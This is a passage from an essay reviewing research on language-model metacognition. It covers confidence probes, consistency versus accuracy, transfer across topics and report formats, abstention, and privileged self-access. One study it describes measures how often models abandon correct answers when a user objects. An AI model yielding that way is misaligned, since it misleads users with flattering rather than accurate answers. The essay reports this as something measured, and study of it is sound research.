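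For each set of questions, the researchers held out whole topics for testing: history, philosophy and computer science from the academic questions, three medical topics including ophthalmology, and multiplication by a single digit from the arithmetic problems. They then trained a copy of each model to predict the original model's accuracy on the remaining questions. They added a small number of new parameters to the copy, along with a *probe*, a formula that turns the network's internal activity into one number between 0 and 1. After training, the copy could no longer answer questions itself.

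### What the trained models tracked

Before training, the researchers asked each model for its percentage chance of being right. The replies were almost unrelated to accuracy on the held-out topics, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the researchers read the estimates from a probe, and the correlation was 0.73. Part of the gain may come from using a probe instead of asking for a number in words, but an untrained probe would have been a meaningless baseline because its values are arbitrary.

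One model, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained to report confidence that was close to its accuracy on the held-out medical questions it reliably got right, but its confidence was far too high on many questions where its accuracy was near zero. Its confidence never fell below 0.25, the accuracy of random guessing. Plotted against accuracy, confidence formed a U, as consistency does in the table. It correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81).

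A predictor that used only consistency would make errors like these. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 on each of 100 medical questions, and that option is right on 80 of them. Consistency is 0.88 on every question, so the predictor has to give them all the same confidence. The best single value is the average accuracy, 0.78, which is much too high for the 20 questions the model gets wrong. If the model were equally firm on 100 history questions but right on only 40, the best value for those would be 0.39. Consistency can help to rank questions within each subject, but turning it into a probability requires knowing how often firm answers in that subject are right.

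On arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and only 0.84 with consistency, and it was low even for wrong answers that the model gave consistently. Across the 10 models, the confidence of those trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy more closely than consistency on arithmetic questions, but the reverse was true on academic and medical questions. The confidence of models trained on academic or medical questions tracked consistency more closely in every test, including on held-out topics from their own subject.

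Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the held-out questions have in common with the training questions. The held-out multiplication problems resemble the other arithmetic problems, whereas philosophy is very different from physics. The researchers found that confidence was closer to accuracy on test questions similar in meaning to the training questions, and closer to consistency on dissimilar ones. The models tracked consistency early in training. Later, on the academic and medical sets, they learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this did not extend to the held-out topics.

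The researchers suggest that a model learns how well it performs on particular topics, but that can't fully explain the arithmetic result. All the held-out problems were multiplications by a single digit, so an average success rate for that category would not distinguish one problem from another. The trained model must have picked up finer patterns, perhaps that it tends to make errors on long numbers.

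### First-person and third-person signals

Yax and colleagues describe tracking consistency as a form of *first-person* metacognition, because the model reads out a property of its own internal state. They compare tracking accuracy to *third-person* metacognition, because the model learns from examples of its own performance, as an outside observer could. If they are right, the signal that generalises is the one that comes from the model's internal state, which would support using transfer as a test of self-evaluation.

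But a signal's source is different from its subject. A model trained on its past successes and failures has learned something about its own performance, much like a student who predicts her exam results from her past marks, even if an observer could have learned it too. The local signal has a third-person source, but it is at least as clearly about the model as the general signal is.

It is harder to say what the general signal is about. Consistency is a property of the model's own probabilities, but those probabilities concern the answer to the question. If a model gives 0.97 to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the concentration of its probabilities reflects how strongly it favors a wrong answer about Australia. This concentration is nearly the softmax confidence that Kanai and colleagues thought might be too simple to count as a metarepresentation.

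On the view that a signal's content depends on its function, the trained confidence is about accuracy, because accuracy is what the training rewarded. High confidence in "Sydney" is then a mistake, not a correct report of high consistency. Consistency is the evidence behind the confidence, much as a person may judge her health by how energetic she feels. On this reading, the confidence is about accuracy whether or not the questions resemble those used in training, and only the evidence behind it changes. Transfer would then show which kinds of evidence still predict accuracy on new tasks, but not which kinds belong to self-evaluation. A critic could still say that the number describes how hard the question is, as Perner would say of a monkey's decision to decline.

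One possible explanation is that the probe only picked up the answer probabilities, which the network computes from its final layer. The researchers tested this by retraining all the models with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence then predicted accuracy less well overall, with a correlation of 0.55 instead of 0.73. On the academic and medical questions, it still followed consistency more closely than accuracy, by about the same margin as before. On arithmetic, where it had followed accuracy more closely, the difference almost disappeared. If the probe had been copying the final output, moving it away from the output should have weakened the link between confidence and consistency most.

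This makes it harder to dismiss consistency tracking as a copy of the answer, but it does not show that the tracking is a judgement about the self. Activity halfway through the network might reflect how familiar the question is, which would help determine how concentrated the answer will be. The result shows that half a network can learn to predict consistency, but because the researchers trained new parameters, it does not show that the network contained such a prediction before that training.

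A more important limitation is that Yax and colleagues trained each model to predict only its own accuracy, with no control for what models have in common. The same questions are often easy for different models, so a model's confidence might follow consistency that they all share. The researchers averaged the results of all 10 models when they compared individual questions, which cannot reveal whether this happened. A better test would train one model to predict another's accuracy and then test it on a distant subject. If its confidence there followed its own consistency more closely than the other model's, it would be using its own state to estimate the other model's accuracy. If its confidence followed both equally closely, the supposedly first-person signal would be available to other models.

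In this experiment, the confidence signal went to the researchers and did not guide the model's behavior. If self-evaluation requires the whole agent to have access to the signal, the trained copies did not evaluate themselves, no matter how well their confidence transferred across tasks.

### From one kind of confidence report to another

Changing the subject of the questions tests generality of source. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) also changed the form of the report, which comes closer to testing generality of use. In one task, a model answered a question and rated its confidence numerically. In the other, it received two questions and chose the one it thought it was more likely to get right. Both reports could draw on the same signal, since a model that can rate its confidence on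 each question should be able to compare the ratings.

The researchers trained two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia. To set the training targets, they sampled several answers to each question, measured the share that matched the most common answer, and converted that share into the accuracy usually found at that level of agreement. The training therefore taught the models to report an accuracy estimate based on their own consistency.

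The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart. Training GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence as a number raised its AUC on new mathematics questions from 0.53 to 0.76. On three unfamiliar question sets, on medicine, law and common misconceptions, the average gain was 0.05.

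Training GPT-4.1-mini on one kind of confidence report did not improve the other. After it learned to compare questions, the AUC of its numerical confidence on the unfamiliar sets was 0.02 lower than before training, a difference that could easily be chance. After it learned to give numbers, it was no better at picking out the question it would get right. These tests changed both the subject and the kind of report. Since some of the benefit had survived a change of subject alone, the change of report probably prevented the transfer.

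On the unfamiliar sets, training on both reports together raised the AUC of GPT-4.1-mini's numerical confidence by 0.03 more than training on numbers alone did, and it also improved the model's comparisons. Llama's numerical confidence improved too, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn the two reports as separate routines, and that joint training encourages partly shared representations. But the models might fail to transfer even if they had a shared signal from the start, because they could still need training to connect it to each kind of output. Brown's monkeys, similarly, may have had a usable signal before they learned to apply it to new tasks. Joint training could also succeed without a shared signal, because more varied practice could improve two separate routines. One test would be to train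 a model to give both reports on mathematics but only numerical confidence on trivia, and then ask it for confidence comparisons between trivia questions.

Some models use confidence to make decisions without any special training. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probabilities of their answers. They then repeated the questions with an extra option to abstain. The models abstained more often on questions where their confidence had been low, even after the researchers controlled for each question's general difficulty. The researchers also changed the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Pushing it in the direction associated with high confidence made the model abstain less, and the opposite push made it abstain more.

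The models' stated confidence also helped predict when they would abstain, beyond what the answer probabilities predicted, although it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) followed this up by asking models first for their confidence and later whether they wanted to stand behind the answer. Stated confidence predicted that decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The pattern also appeared in four models that reason at length before answering.

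Stated confidence could be only a rough estimate of correctness and still predict abstention better than it predicts correctness, because the model might abstain whenever that estimate falls below a cut-off. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, but barely predicted whether the answer was right.

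Such a signal carries information about the model's own later behaviour, and the model can use it, or something closely related, in a decision, so it is a good candidate for being self-directed. But it is a poor evaluation, just as someone's determination to defend a claim is a poor guide to whether the claim is true.

### Privileged access as a rival test

Hampton's private cues suggest a different test, which is whether a system can judge itself better than an outsider could. Philosophers call this advantage *privileged access*. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) includes it in its definition of introspection, under which a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

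They illustrate the point with an experimenter who takes a sleeping woman's temperature. When the woman wakes, she reads the thermometer and correctly reports that she has a fever. Her report is about herself and depends on her actual temperature, but it is not introspection, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

Their experiment used a different kind of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Four models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether their own setting was high or low. When the instructions asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", and when they asked for a factual one, "low", whatever the real setting was. The models were no better at judging themselves than at judging one another, and neither kind of judgement beat chance. The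 experiment is therefore an example of failed self-report and doesn't show what happens when a model can successfully predict something about itself.

Language models can learn to predict whether an answer is correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict their own success and each other's on academic questions. When the predictor could read the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the right answers. When the predictor could read only the question, neither model had a clear advantage in predicting itself. For example, Llama's forecasts of its own success were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's forecasts of Llama's success were right 78.2% of the time.

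Those percentages are less informative than they look because Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so a predictor that always forecast success for it would score about the same. A private signal could easily have gone undetected in such a comparison.

Xiao and colleagues found stronger evidence by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models, including its own. It then predicted its own correctness better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record (AUC 0.87 against 0.84). It had more training examples than the copy, but most were about other models and should have been little help if judging one's own answers were a special skill. It also predicted the successes of Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data, better than a copy trained specifically on Phi-3-mini's record.

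The general predictor also passed a transfer test. After training on academic questions, it ranked trivia answers by their chance of being right as well as a predictor trained on trivia did, with an AUC of 0.90 for both. Its probabilities were less reliable, missing the actual success rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points instead of 2.3. Adjusting them with 5% of the trivia data reduced the average error to 3.1 points. As with the firm answers in medicine and history, the ranking carried over, but the conversion to probabilities had to be partly relearned.

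This is a serious problem for the view that transfer is sufficient for self-evaluation. When Qwen predicts which of Llama's answers are right, it is evaluating Llama, even if its predictions remain good on a new subject and so meet the transfer criterion. Therefore, when a model's confidence in its own answers transfers just as well, the transfer alone cannot show that the confidence is about the model itself. The model may only have learned which kinds of question tend to be answered wrongly and which kinds of answer tend to be wrong.

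### Questions on which models disagree

If two models get the same questions right and wrong, an outsider can predict whether one will answer correctly by judging whether the other would. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that this could hide a real private signal. In their experiments, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

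They trained simple probes to predict a model's success from its own internal activity or from another model's activity on the same question. Across all questions, a model's own activity gave no reliable advantage. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activity had a small advantage on factual questions but still none in mathematics. A larger model with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on two of the three factual sets.

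The advantage is very small. For Gemma-2-9B on trivia questions, the published figures imply an AUC of about 0.53 using the model's own activity and 0.50 using that of the best outside model. The comparison also puts the outside model at a disadvantage, because on these questions the two models had opposite results. Any signal in the outside model's activity about its own success therefore leads to the wrong prediction for Gemma. The difference suggests that private information exists, but it overstates how much that information adds.

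The split between facts and mathematics fits the results of Yax and colleagues quite well. On arithmetic, their models tracked accuracy, which they called the third-person signal, and Ashuach and colleagues found that an outsider could predict mathematical success just as well. For factual questions, the private advantage began to appear between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and consistency tracking on the academic and medical questions was already present at the halfway point. The two studies used different models and measures, so this match is only suggestive. It would make sense if an outsider could judge how hard a calculation is but not which facts a particular model has learned.

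### Larger models and other kinds of self-knowledge

Evidence is mixed on whether models have privileged access to other facts about themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) is the best-known positive result.

The models in *Looking Inward* learned to predict how they would respond to hypothetical prompts, and did so more accurately than other models trained on records of the same behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that models with different training may differ in how well they learn to make such predictions, so a model's advantage in predicting its own behaviour need not come from introspection.

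Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They measured the behaviour of 12 model versions in nine evaluations, one of which tested how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They then showed each model the exact test questions and asked it to predict its own behaviour. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.24. When they asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Averaging the *other* models' predictions about themselves gave a better prediction, with a correlation of 0.35. The larger models' predictions about themselves fitted the behaviour of smaller models about as well as they fitted the larger models' own behaviour.

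Only one of the nine evaluations measured how often answers were right. On that evaluation, the models had difficulty with the same subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, so there was little for a model to know about itself in particular. The result is therefore better evidence about models' knowledge of their own behaviour than about their confidence in answers.

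They also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but not much better at predicting other kinds. The training also changed their behaviour, so a model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before training. The trained copies in the study by Yax and colleagues are an extreme case, because they could no longer answer questions and were predicting the accuracy of a model that could.

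### Whether self-evaluation needs privileged access

Privileged access is a useful test of where a report comes from. If no outsider can match a model's predictions about itself, those predictions probably depend on something inside the model. It is an odd definition of self-evaluation, though, since a model could stop qualifying only because outsiders got better at predicting it. Suppose a chess player can tell which of her moves were careless, and her coach then learns to spot them just as reliably and with no more effort. She has lost her advantage, but if she was evaluating herself before, she still is, because her own judgement hasn't changed.

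Song and colleagues can accept this because they are interested in the practical value of a model's report. They want to know when it offers something that external evaluators don't, and the answer can change whenever those evaluators get better tools.

Private information also does not have to be about the system that has it. A monkey's percept of a display is private to the monkey, but it is about the display. The small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found could likewise come from whether a model has retrieved a particular fact, which is information that other models' activity does not contain. To show that the model also represents its own success at retrieving the fact, researchers would need to find a state that can be wrong about that success and that the model uses to determine whether to answer.
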